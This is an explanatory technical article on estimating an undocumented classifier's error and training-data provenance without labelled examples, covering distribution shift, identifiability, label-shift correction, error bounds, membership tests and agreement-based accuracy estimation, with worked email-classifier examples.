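# Estimating an undocumented model's error and training data without labelled examples

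## A trained model with no record of its data

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program does well on a collection of examples, the training set. The trained model runs without those examples, so anyone with a copy of the weights can use it. Many people who run models did not train them and have never seen the data.

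Suppose an engineer at a mail-order company downloads a text classifier from Hugging Face, a public repository of models. The classifier labels each email "complaint" or "other" and gives a probability for the label. Its page lists only a name and a file size. The engineer wants to know how often the model will be wrong on the company's own email. They also want to know its training-data provenance, meaning which documents, datasets or kinds of data its maker trained it on, either directly or through a base model (an earlier model that the maker adapted by further training, or fine-tuning). This is an undocumented model, which means the person examining it doesn't know its training set or data distribution. A data distribution is the full range of possible examples and how often each kind occurs.

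### How often the record is missing

The engineer's position is common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million Hugging Face models and reports that 67.04% had a model card, the platform's standard documentation page. The median card was about 238 words long, and a card need not mention data at all. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that of 1,922,385 models in August 2025, 7.1% had a tag for training datasets and 29.6% had one for a base model. Tag counts miss models whose makers may have described the data only in prose, and they include tags that don't identify any particular data. The "dataset" that Laufer and colleagues found most often was "imagefolder", a generic name for a folder of pictures.

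Popular models have better records. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports some dataset information for 39.35% of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, though part of the difference may come from the study's extraction tool, which uses the card as well as the tags. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports a card of some form for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models. Error rates are less common than cards. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) cites an analysis of 63,000 models in which 13.4% reported accuracy.

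Large companies have the resources to disclose more about their training data, but most don't. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 disclosure items, and the average score was 40.69. Five items cover the training data's size, languages and subject domains, whether outsiders can access it, and whether the description would let someone else rebuild it. The average on those five was 15%, and eight companies scored zero. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported results. This omission also affects estimates of error, because a model trained on the test questions will look better than it is. Developers that release their weights can still score low. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the summary page for the same exercise, lists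 DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26, and both release their weights. Copyright lawsuits give developers a reason not to disclose their data, but IBM earned every one of the data points, so withholding this information is at least partly a choice.

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty began on 2 August 2025, enforcement began a year later, and models already on the market have until August 2027, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the required form as a "common minimal baseline". The summary must list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. By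 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues could find five published summaries, none from a major provider. That count predates enforcement, so it is a poor guide to how many exist now. In California, a training-data transparency act, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*.

Even a perfect EU summary would help the engineer little, because it lists data sources but doesn't include the training set or an error rate. The duty to publish it also falls on providers of general-purpose models, and whoever uploaded a small email classifier is unlikely to be one.

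### Error, and error on what

Let f(x) be the model's answer to an input x, and let y be the correct answer. Let P be a stated distribution of inputs paired with their correct answers. The generalisation error of f on P is its expected error on new inputs from P. For a classifier, this is the probability that f(x) ≠ y for a new pair (x, y) drawn from P.

A model's error depends heavily on the distribution P. The same classifier might be wrong on 5% of a bank's emails and 30% of a hospital's, so an error rate is meaningless without a stated distribution. The target distribution is the one on which the examiner wants to know the error, and the source distribution is the one on which the maker trained the model. The examiner of an undocumented model can choose the target but does not know the source.

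The generalisation gap is the error on new inputs minus the error on the training set. If the classifier is wrong on 2% of its training emails and 11% of new ones, the gap is nine percentage points. Nobody can compute the gap without the training set, because the 2% is measured there. An 11% error on new emails is consistent with a gap of 11 points, if the model memorised its training set perfectly, or a gap of zero, if it did just as badly in training. Even a good estimate of the gap doesn't give the error on new inputs unless the training error is also known. The terminology can mislead, because some papers use "generalization error" to mean the gap, as *Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, 2026) does.

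Covariate shift and label shift are two simple ways that source and target can differ. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for a given input does not. Suppose the classifier errs on 3% of short emails and 12% of long ones. If long emails go from 20% of the mail to 70%, its overall error rises from 4.8% to 9.3%. Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change while the inputs within each class look the same. Suppose the classifier misses 20% of complaints and wrongly flags 5% of other mail. When complaints make up 10% of the mail, its error is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5%. If a product recall raises complaints to 40%, the error rises to 11%.

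Either assumption lets a method transfer knowledge from source to target, but both refer to a source distribution, which the examiner of an undocumented model does not have.

An examiner could also estimate the error without labels if the classifier were known to be well calibrated on the target emails. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer, and the model is well calibrated if, at every level of confidence c, a share c of its answers is correct. For example, if the classifier has a confidence of 0.9 on each of 200 emails, about 180 of its answers should be right; if only 150 are, it is overconfident. Over all the emails, a well-calibrated model's accuracy equals its average confidence, so an average confidence of 0.88 on unlabelled mail would imply an error of 12%. But checking calibration requires labels, and good calibration on the source does not guarantee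 it on the target. Unlabelled inputs alone provably do not determine the error, so the examiner has to make some assumption of this kind.

### Two meanings of "without labels"

Papers describe methods as working "without labels" in two different situations. In the first, the examiner has only the model and perhaps some unlabelled inputs from the target. In the second, the examiner has labelled examples from the source but none from the target.

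Some methods described as "label-free" still need labelled source data. A simple one runs the model on 1,000 labelled source emails and counts the mistakes, say 80, or 8%. It then finds the confidence level below which 8% of those emails fall, say 0.7. Finally, it runs the model on the unlabelled target emails and counts how many fall below 0.7. If 15% do, the predicted error is 15%. The method uses no target labels, so "label-free" is a fair enough description for a company that trained its own model and now wants to monitor it. But the threshold of 0.7 came from source labels. The engineer with the downloaded classifier has no source examples, labelled or otherwise, and so can't take the first step.

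Many methods described as label-free still need the source data. An examiner without it can substitute a public dataset that they guess is similar, but the estimate is then only as good as that guess. Ordinary testing on a few hundred hand-labelled target emails would often be better, and it requires none of these methods.

### Reading a test for training data

Without a record of the training data, an examiner also lacks labels for which examples were in it. Membership inference means deciding whether a particular example was in the training set. Dataset inference combines weak signals of membership from many examples to test whether the maker used a whole dataset. To measure how well such a test works, the examiner needs a held-out set of examples that the maker certainly did not use. Text written after the model's release could serve, but it may differ from older text in ways unrelated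 to training.

The false positive rate is the share of true non-members that a test flags as members. If it flags 30 of 1,000 held-out documents, the rate is 3%. Even at this rate, most flagged documents can be non-members when few candidates were in the training set. For example, if 100 of 10,000 candidate documents were in the training set, a test that catches half of them flags 50 members and 297 of the 9,900 non-members. Only about one in seven flagged documents is a member.

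A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Suppose an examiner has ten pairs of documents, each containing one from a suspect dataset and a comparable one that has never been published. If the model trained on neither, each document in a pair is equally likely to receive the higher probability from the model. If the suspect document scores higher in nine of the ten pairs, p is about 0.011, because the chance of nine or more such results by luck is 11/1,024. This is not the probability that the model did not train on the dataset. The test also depends on the documents being comparable, since suspect documents in plainer or more familiar prose could score higher every time without the model having seen them. An examiner who tests 100 datasets that the model did not train on, at a threshold of 0.01, should expect about one false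 alarm.

AUC (area under the curve) summarises how well a score separates members from non-members across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two members score 0.9 and 0.6, and two non-members score 0.7 and 0.2, the member scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. A test with a good AUC can still be useless at the low false positive rates needed to support an accusation.

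### What the examiner can see and afford to run

The engineer has the weights, and therefore the fullest access: they can run the model, inspect its internals and train it further. A hosted service gives users less. Some services return output probabilities, either for each possible answer or for each next token (a word or piece of a word), which is enough to measure confidence and run many membership tests. Others return only text. Repeating a query can then recover a few of the missing probabilities, though this is impractical for long documents. If the service samples its answers at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, and 83 of 100 repeats give the same short answer, the probability of that answer is about 0.83, with a standard error of roughly four percentage points.

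The computation required varies far more than the access required. The table gives rough estimates for a language model with seven billion weights. The figures assume a single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and they use the common rules of thumb of two arithmetic operations per weight per token to run a model and six to train one.

| Work | What it requires | Operations | Time on one chip |
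|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum calculation for every layer | Weights; no inputs | About 10¹⁴ | Minutes |
| Forward passes (running the model) on 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens | Weights, or a hosted service | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | About 6 minutes |
| Fine-tuning once through the same documents | Weights, in most cases | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | About 18 minutes |
| Training one reference model on a trillion tokens | A training set of the examiner's own | 4.2 × 10²² | More than 3 years |

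The spectrum calculation takes each layer's weight matrix W and finds the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are called the weight spectrum. It needs no data, but it is slower than its operation count suggests because eigenvalue routines use the hardware inefficiently. A reference model is a model the examiner trains with or without particular data to see what difference that data makes. An examiner can train dozens of reference models for an email classifier, but most people can't train even one for a large language model. They have to train much smaller models instead and assume that what they learn carries over to the original.

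## What unlabelled inputs can prove about accuracy

Suppose the engineer runs the downloaded classifier on 10,000 of the company's emails, and it labels 41% of them "complaint". The engineer has the weights, the emails and the outputs but no correct answers, and so can't calculate the classifier's accuracy without assuming something about those answers.

The simplest proof that unlabelled inputs alone can't determine a classifier's accuracy uses two imaginary companies that receive exactly the same emails. Each email's correct label at one company is the opposite of its correct label at the other, so a classifier with accuracy a at one has accuracy 1 − a at the other. The weights, emails, outputs and confidences are the same at both, so any method that uses only these gives both companies the same estimate. If the true accuracies are 90% and 10%, that estimate is off by at least 40 percentage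 points for at least one of them.

An examiner can reasonably assume that no real company would swap every label, but that assumption comes from what the examiner knows about email, not from the weights. Smaller versions of the swap do happen. One company might count a polite refund request as a complaint while another doesn't, or a classifier's file might name its outputs only 0 and 1, leaving the user to guess which is which. The weights depend on the labels the maker used in training, but not on how the engineer's company would label the same emails.

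### When accuracy is identifiable

A quantity is identifiable if an unlimited number of the available observations would determine it uniquely. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) examines when target accuracy is identifiable for someone who has much more information than the engineer. This person knows the complete source distribution, including labels, and the exact distribution of target inputs, but not the correct labels for those inputs.

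The theorem places no restriction on the classifier. Accuracy is then identifiable if and only if this knowledge and the examiner's assumptions about the shift leave only one possible labelling rule for the target. A labelling rule gives the probability of each label for each input, since two careful readers might label the same email differently.

The proof is short when there are two labels, 0 and 1. If only one rule is possible, the examiner can compute the error by averaging, over the target inputs, the probability that the rule gives a label other than f(x).

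Suppose two rules are still possible, and let r(x) and s(x) be the probabilities they give to label 1. Suppose also that these probabilities differ on some share of the target inputs. Let f be a classifier that outputs 0 where r(x) is larger than s(x), 1 where r(x) is smaller, and either label where they are equal.

- Where f answers 0, it is wrong with probability r(x) under one rule and s(x) under the other, and r(x) is larger.
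- Where f answers 1, it is wrong with probability 1 − r(x) or 1 − s(x), and 1 − r(x) is larger.

So f has a higher error under r than under s, and the difference is the average of |r(x) − s(x)| over the target inputs. If the rules give 0.8 and 0.3 on half the emails and agree on the rest, the two errors differ by 25 percentage points. Both rules fit everything the examiner knows, so the examiner cannot tell which error is correct.

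The theorem's proof depends on choosing a classifier to suit the two rival rules, but the engineer has one fixed classifier, whose accuracy may be identifiable even when the labels are not. Suppose billing and delivery emails are equally common, and the engineer's assumptions leave two possibilities: the classifier is wrong on 10% of billing emails and 30% of delivery emails, or the reverse. Its overall error is 20% in both cases. But the engineer would need strong assumptions to narrow the possibilities this far. If any shift is possible, the correct label might match f(x) on every target email or on none of them, so any fixed classifier's accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

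It follows that no method of estimating accuracy works under every kind of shift. Two situations can share the same source data and the same target inputs but have different accuracies. A method that uses only the shared data gives the same estimate for both, so it is wrong in at least one. Garg and colleagues accept that this applies to their own method, average thresholded confidence, the calculation described earlier with a confidence threshold of 0.7. Only experiments can measure how often real shifts make a given method fail.

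### Covariate shift and importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the labelling rule doesn't change, so it can be learned from labelled source data, at least for the kinds of input that the source contains.

Let e(x) be the probability that the classifier is wrong on input x, and let p_s(x) and p_t(x) be how often x occurs in the source and the target. The target error is the sum of p_t(x) × e(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing by p_s(x) gives

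target error = sum over x of p_s(x) × [p_t(x) / p_s(x)] × e(x).

This is an average over source examples, with each mistake weighted by p_t(x)/p_s(x). The method is called importance weighting.

In the earlier example, the error rate was 3% on short emails and 12% on long ones, and long emails went from 20% of the mail to 70%. Among 1,000 labelled source emails, 800 are short and contain 24 mistakes, and 200 are long and also contain 24 mistakes. The weight is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for a short email and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for a long one. The weighted count of mistakes is 24 × 0.375 + 24 × 3.5 = 93, so the estimated target error is 9.3%, which is correct.

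Real emails differ in far more than length, and nobody can write down how often each possible email occurs, so the examiner has to estimate the weights, for example by training another classifier to tell source emails from target emails. The error estimate also becomes unstable when the source has few examples of something common in the target. If long emails were only 1% of the source, each would have a weight of 70. A sample of 1,000 source emails would contain about ten of them, and one more mistake among them would raise the estimated error by seven percentage points.

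If the source has no examples of some target inputs, calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states that importance weighting converges on the right answer if the source covers every input that the target can produce, but otherwise may not without further assumptions. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) notes that the source's labelling rule is undefined outside the range of the source data, so the target's rule has nothing to match there.

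If the source data covers only some of the inputs, it still gives a range for the overall accuracy. Suppose 70% of the company's emails resemble the source data, and the weighted accuracy on those is 90%. The other 30% are in a language that the source didn't include. The covered emails contribute 0.7 × 90% = 63 percentage points of accuracy, and the uncovered ones contribute between 0 and 30, so the overall accuracy is between 63% and 93%. The width of this range equals the uncovered share, which more unlabelled emails would help estimate more precisely but wouldn't shrink. If the engineer assumes that the classifier gets at least half of the foreign-language emails right, the range narrows to between 78% and 93%, but the unlabelled emails provide no evidence for that assumption.

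### Label shift and the confusion matrix

Under label shift, only the class proportions change. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses this to estimate the new proportions from the classifier's outputs alone.

The method relies on the fact that a classifier's output depends only on the input. If complaints look the same in source and target, the classifier catches the same share of them in both. Suppose that on labelled source emails it catches 90% of complaints and correctly passes 80% of other mail, so it wrongly flags the remaining 20%. Let π be the unknown share of complaints in the target. The share of target emails that the classifier flags must then be

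0.9 × π + 0.2 × (1 − π).

The engineer observed 41%. Setting the expression equal to 0.41 gives 0.7 × π = 0.21, so π = 30%. The accuracy is therefore 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 80% = 83%. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) derives the same kind of formula separately for each demographic group, so that class proportions can change by different amounts across groups.

With more than two classes, the calculation uses a confusion matrix C. Its entry in row i and column j is the share of source examples that belong to class j and that the classifier assigns to class i. Let μ be the list of predicted class shares on the target, and w the list of ratios of each class's target share to its source share. Under label shift μ = Cw, so the examiner finds w by inverting C. The correction works even if the classifier is inaccurate and badly calibrated. Lipton and colleagues learned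 after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a version of this method in 1966 to correct for errors in screening tests. The same algebra can help estimate the mixture of data in a training set.

Two conditions must hold besides label shift. Every class in the target must also occur in the source, and C must be invertible, which fails if the classifier can't distinguish some of the classes at all. If it barely distinguishes them, the estimates are unreliable. In the example, the engineer divides by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimate of π by about 1.4 points. If the classifier flagged 55% of complaints and 50% of other mail, the divisor would be 0.05, and the same error would change the estimate by 20 points. Sampling error can also produce a negative estimate for a rare class's share.

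If label shift doesn't hold, the answer can be badly wrong with no visible sign. Suppose the company launches a new product and customers complain about it in unfamiliar terms. Complaints rise to 60% of the mail, but the classifier now catches only 55% of them. It flags 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 20% = 41% of the emails, the same as before. The correction still gives 83% accuracy, but the true figure is 65%.

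### Two answers from the same data

Covariate shift and label shift can both fit the same observations but imply different accuracies. For example, a classifier might label an email a complaint exactly when it contains the word "refund". In a source sample of 1,000 emails, 90 of the 100 complaints contain the word, as do 180 of the 900 other emails. In the target, 41% of emails contain it.

If this is label shift, the calculation above applies, so 30% of the target emails are complaints and the accuracy is 83%. If it is covariate shift, an email with the word is still a complaint 90 times in 270, or one third of the time, and an email without it is still ordinary mail 720 times in 730. The accuracy is then 41% × 1/3 + 59% × 720/730, or about 72%, and only 14% of the emails are complaints. The engineer would have the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled emails in both cases, and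 could not tell which accuracy is right even with an unlimited supply of either.

Knowing how the data arise can help in choosing between label shift and covariate shift. Lipton and colleagues suggest assuming label shift when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift when the input causes the label. An angry customer writes an angry email, which favours label shift. But if the company defines a complaint as any email that asks for money back, the text determines the label, which favours covariate shift. If a hidden factor affects both the text and the label, neither assumption is exactly true.

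In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured how far off an accuracy estimate can be when the wrong method is chosen. Their model predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. In one scenario, the user population changed so that more users had low activity. In another, a database fault recorded zero activity for a random half of users, whose real activity had not changed. A third scenario combined the two. They compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which matches each new record to a labelled old one and reuses the old label. Optimal transport suits a fault that changes the recorded inputs but not the true outcomes. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall.

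| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting was nearly perfect for the real change in behaviour. For the database fault, it did worse than assuming that nothing had changed, because it treated active users with missing records as inactive users who were likely to cancel. When both changes happened together, making no correction worked better than either correction. These results show that a correction can be worse than none, but they come from one dataset with simulated changes, so the exact numbers won't apply to other models.

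### Looser assumptions and more unlabelled data

Researchers have looked for assumptions weaker than covariate or label shift that still determine a model's accuracy from unlabelled inputs. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proposes sparse joint shift, in which the labels and a few input features may change together, but the distribution of the remaining features given those labels and features stays the same.

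*Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (Choi, 2026) studies a family of shifts in which the ratio between target and source has a chosen mathematical form. Even if the true shift belongs to the family, another member may produce the same target inputs. For example, if the inputs carry no information about the label in the source, the class proportions can change without any change in the inputs. Choi therefore separates three questions: whether the family contains the true shift, whether the target inputs are enough to identify it, and how accurately a finite sample can estimate it. More data helps only with the third question.

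Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a related result about prediction sets, which are lists of plausible labels that a model gives instead of a single answer. For every class, the list should include the correct label at least, say, 90% of the time. They compare two target distributions with identical inputs. In email terms, the first has complaints only among emails that the classifier scores as fairly likely complaints, while the second also has many among low-scoring emails. To catch 90% of complaints in the second case, the lists must include "complaint" for low-scoring emails too, but those extra entries are useless in the first case. A procedure without target labels cannot distinguish the two cases, however many unlabelled emails it uses.

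The proposition concerns prediction sets, not accuracy, but the obstacle is the same, and labels remove it in both settings. In an experiment with 60 classes of human action, Han and colleagues' method needed 74 labelled target examples per class to give a guaranteed, non-trivial rule for every class.

Unlabelled inputs can be decisive when the examiner already has a short list of possibilities. In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) assume that at least one of several ways of summarising the inputs connects the source to the target. In some of their examples, labelled source data alone are enough to find it. In others, two summaries work equally well on the source, but one places the target inputs far from any source data, so unlabelled inputs rule it out. Sometimes both summaries fit all the unlabelled data, and only target labels can decide between them. Their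 theorems are about learning a new classifier, not estimating the accuracy of an existing one.

### An error bound with one unknown term

Another approach is to bound the error from above instead of estimating it. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) gives an upper bound that holds for any classifier h, including one that someone else trained.

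The bound uses a collection F of comparison classifiers. For each f in F, find the share of target inputs on which h and f disagree, and subtract f's error on the labelled source data. The largest result over all of F is the shift multiaccuracy error. An examiner can estimate it without any target labels. The other ingredient, λ, is the smallest possible sum of source error and target error for a single member of F. It is small if some classifier in the collection does well on both distributions. The bound is

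target error of h ≤ shift multiaccuracy error + λ.

To see why, let f* be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong on a target input, either f* is wrong too or h disagrees with f*. So the target error of h is at most the target error of f* plus the rate at which h and f* disagree on target inputs. By definition, that rate is at most the source error of f* plus the shift multiaccuracy error. The two errors of f* add up to λ, so the target error of h is at most λ plus the shift multiaccuracy error. If the shift multiaccuracy error is 3% and λ is 5%, h is wrong on at most 8% of target inputs.

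This improves on an older bound, which had an additional term for the error of the best classifier on the training data. The identifiability theorem still applies, because λ depends on the target labels and in general nobody can estimate it without them. In the label swap, where the inputs stay the same and every label flips, a classifier with a source error of 4% has a target error of 96%. The two errors add up to 1 for every member of F, so λ is 1 and the bound is useless. The examiner would see no change in the shift multiaccuracy error.

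### Checking the assumptions when the source is unknown

Unlabelled data can sometimes refute label shift but can't confirm it. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) concludes that nobody can verify covariate shift or label shift without target labels. That is compatible with the test for label shift that Lipton and colleagues describe, which uses no target labels. It reweights the labelled source data to the estimated class proportions and checks whether the resulting inputs look like the target's. In the "refund" example, label shift implies that between 20% and 90% of target emails contain the word. A figure of 15% in a large sample would rule out label shift, whereas 41% is consistent with both label shift and covariate shift. Covariate shift is harder to test, since it allows the inputs to change in any way. Unlabelled inputs can show that the source doesn't cover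 the target, but not that the labelling rule has changed.

A hospital's model may receive images from a new scanner or a sicker group of patients. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes a method that estimates the new proportion of each disease, adjusts for it, and then tests whether the images still differ from a reference set. A remaining difference suggests that the images themselves have changed. The method can separate the kinds of shift it was designed for, but it requires the reference set.

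Without source data or a reference set, an examiner cannot compute a confusion matrix, test for label shift or tell whether the source data covered the target inputs. The examiner can check only the target inputs and the model's outputs on them, and these are consistent with any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

Both corrections can work without the missing training data, however, because they treat the classifier as a fixed function. The labelled examples don't have to come from the training set or even resemble it. Lipton and colleagues note that their method can use an existing classifier whose training data have little to do with the source or the target distribution. The engineer could label 500 of the company's emails from March, measure how often the classifier catches complaints and passes other mail, and then use the share of April's emails it flags to estimate its accuracy that month.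 The March emails would take the place of the unknown source data. The computation requires one run of the classifier per email and a little arithmetic.

The April estimate would still depend on complaints looking the same as they did in March. Labelling 300 randomly chosen April emails would avoid that assumption and, at an accuracy of about 83%, give a standard error of roughly two percentage points.

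## What agreement among several models can prove about their errors

Suppose the engineer downloads two more email classifiers and runs all three, A, B and C, on the same 10,000 emails. The engineer can then measure an agreement rate for each pair, the share of emails on which the two models give the same answer. If A and B disagree about whether an email is a complaint, exactly one of them is wrong. So if they agree on 74% of the emails, their error rates add up to at least 26%, and they can't both be more than 87% accurate.

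This limit assumes only that every email has a correct label. But it is only an upper limit, and by the same reasoning the average accuracy of A and B could be as low as 13%. To estimate accuracy from agreement rates, the engineer has to assume something about how the models' mistakes are related. Most methods assume independent errors, meaning that among emails with the same correct label, A is wrong equally often whether B is right or wrong.

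The methods in this section need only the models' answers, so they work on hosted models as well as downloaded ones. They involve running each model once on each email and doing a little arithmetic.

### Majority votes and the Dawid-Skene method

The simplest way to grade several models without labels is to treat the majority answer as correct. Suppose A, B and C are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate on both classes, with independent errors. They then match the majority on 89%, 85% and 77% of the emails. B and C look better than they are because when both make the same mistake, they are graded as right and A as wrong. When A disagrees with the other two, A is right 49% of the time.

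Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed the same problem in medicine, where several observers record facts about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. Their method can start from the majority vote and then correct it. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) sets out the steps for classifiers:

1. Guess the correct label of each item.
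2. Treat the guesses as true, and estimate each class's share of the items and each classifier's confusion matrix.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability of each label for each item, which gives reliable classifiers more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers settle.

In a simplified version of the email example, where each classifier has a single accuracy for both classes, the first correction changes the estimated accuracies from 89%, 85% and 77% to 88%, 82% and 72%. With enough emails, further rounds move them slowly towards 90%, 80% and 70%. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", but it can settle on a solution that is better only than similar solutions, so the result can depend on the starting guess. Statisticians still use the model, and *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* presents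 software for it and includes an example in which anaesthetists rate patients.

### The agreement equations

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, work directly from agreement rates. Two models with two possible answers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives the agreement equation:

agreement rate = 1 − (error of A) − (error of B) + 2 × (share of items on which both are wrong).

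This equation holds exactly on any test, whether or not the errors are independent. But three models give three such equations and six unknowns: three individual error rates and three joint error rates. If the errors are independent, the joint rates can be calculated from the individual ones, which leaves only three unknowns.

The solution is short if each model is also equally accurate on both classes. Let e be twice a model's accuracy minus one, so that e is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. Let c be twice an agreement rate minus one. If A and B have accuracies p and q, they agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Doubling this and subtracting one gives (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so each c is the product of two e's:

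c(AB) = e(A) × e(B), c(AC) = e(A) × e(C), c(BC) = e(B) × e(C).

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves e(A)² = c(AB) × c(AC) / c(BC).

Suppose the agreement rates are 0.74 for A and B, 0.66 for A and C, and 0.62 for B and C. The three values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so e(A)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. If e(A) is 0.8, then e(B) is 0.6 and e(C) is 0.4, and the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. With 10,000 emails, the standard error of A's estimated accuracy is a little under one percentage point.

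But e(A) could also be −0.8, which gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. This is the label swap from the previous section, and agreement alone can't rule it out, however many emails or models there are. So the engineer has to assume that most of the models are better than chance. Even then, two models would not be enough, because c(AB) = 0.48 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 but also 1 and 0.74. A third model that guesses at random doesn't help, since both of its c's are zero and the formula for A becomes zero divided by zero.

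Known relations between labels can sometimes eliminate the mirror solution. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017), a later paper with the same main title, considers classifiers that sort noun phrases into categories. Nothing can be both a city and an animal, so if one classifier labels a phrase a city and another labels it an animal, at least one is wrong. Reversing every answer can break such a rule, and we can then tell which solution is right.

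### When accuracy differs between classes

In *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) argues that Platanios and colleagues' solution for independent models is wrong. Their solution assumes that the share of items two models both get wrong equals the product of their overall error rates. This is true if each model is equally accurate on both classes, as in the derivation above, but generally false otherwise.

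For example, suppose half the emails are complaints, and each of three classifiers misses 40% of complaints but never flags other mail. Each is then 80% accurate. If their errors are independent within each class, any two of them both miss 16% of complaints, which is 8% of all emails. Multiplying their overall error rates gives only 4%. Each pair agrees on 76% of emails, and from this the three-model formula gives an accuracy of 86%, six points too high. The estimate is too high because complaints are harder for all three models, so their errors overlap more than the formula assumes.

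Corrada-Emmanuel's other objection is weaker. He argues that the formula is wrong because its square root can give irrational numbers, while an accuracy on a finite test must be a ratio of whole numbers. But when the errors are exactly independent and each model is equally accurate on both classes, the root is always rational. In the example with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the product of the three c's is 0.036864, and its square root is 0.192.

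A method from statistics handles unequal accuracies by using covariance instead of agreement. If "complaint" counts as +1 and "other" as −1, the covariance of two models is the average product of their answers minus the product of their average answers. In the 80% example, the average product is 0.52 and each model's average answer is −0.4, so the covariance is 0.52 − 0.16 = 0.36. Its square root is 0.6, which corresponds to the correct accuracy of 80%.

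Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, prove the general result. A model's balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracies on the two classes. Let g be twice the balanced accuracy minus one, and let b be the share of complaints minus the share of other mail. Under independent errors, the covariance of models i and j is

g(i) × g(j) × (1 − b²).

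With many models, these covariances form a matrix. Each off-diagonal entry is the product of two numbers, one for each model in the pair, so the matrix is rank one apart from its diagonal. Its leading eigenvector is the list of g's multiplied by an unknown constant. This is enough to rank the models by balanced accuracy, again assuming that most beat chance, but not to calculate their accuracies, because b is unknown.

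*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) finds b by considering the models three at a time. For each item, it subtracts each model's average answer from its answer on that item, then multiplies the results for the three models. The average of this product over all items is −2b(1 − b²) × g(i) × g(j) × g(k). Together with the covariances, this average determines b and then each model's accuracy on each class. The estimates' errors shrink in proportion to the square root of the number of items, so four times as many emails halve them. With more than two classes, the method still recovers the class shares and each model's accuracy on each class, but the paper proves that it can't in general recover the full confusion matrices. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) uses the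 two-class method to combine classifiers in searches for new particles.

### Mistakes that the models share

All of these estimates can be badly wrong if the models make the same mistakes for reasons other than the class. For example, the three classifiers above might have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on only 90% of the emails and all give the same wrong answer on the other 10%, perhaps because they learned from data with the same labelling error. Their agreement rates would then rise to 0.766, 0.694 and 0.658, and the three-model formula would give the following estimates.

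| Classifier | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The estimates are 9 to 11 percentage points too high, although the true accuracies have fallen. The agreement rates would have been exactly the same if all three models had answered that 10% correctly. The true accuracies would then be 0.91, 0.82 and 0.73, and every estimate would be within about one point.

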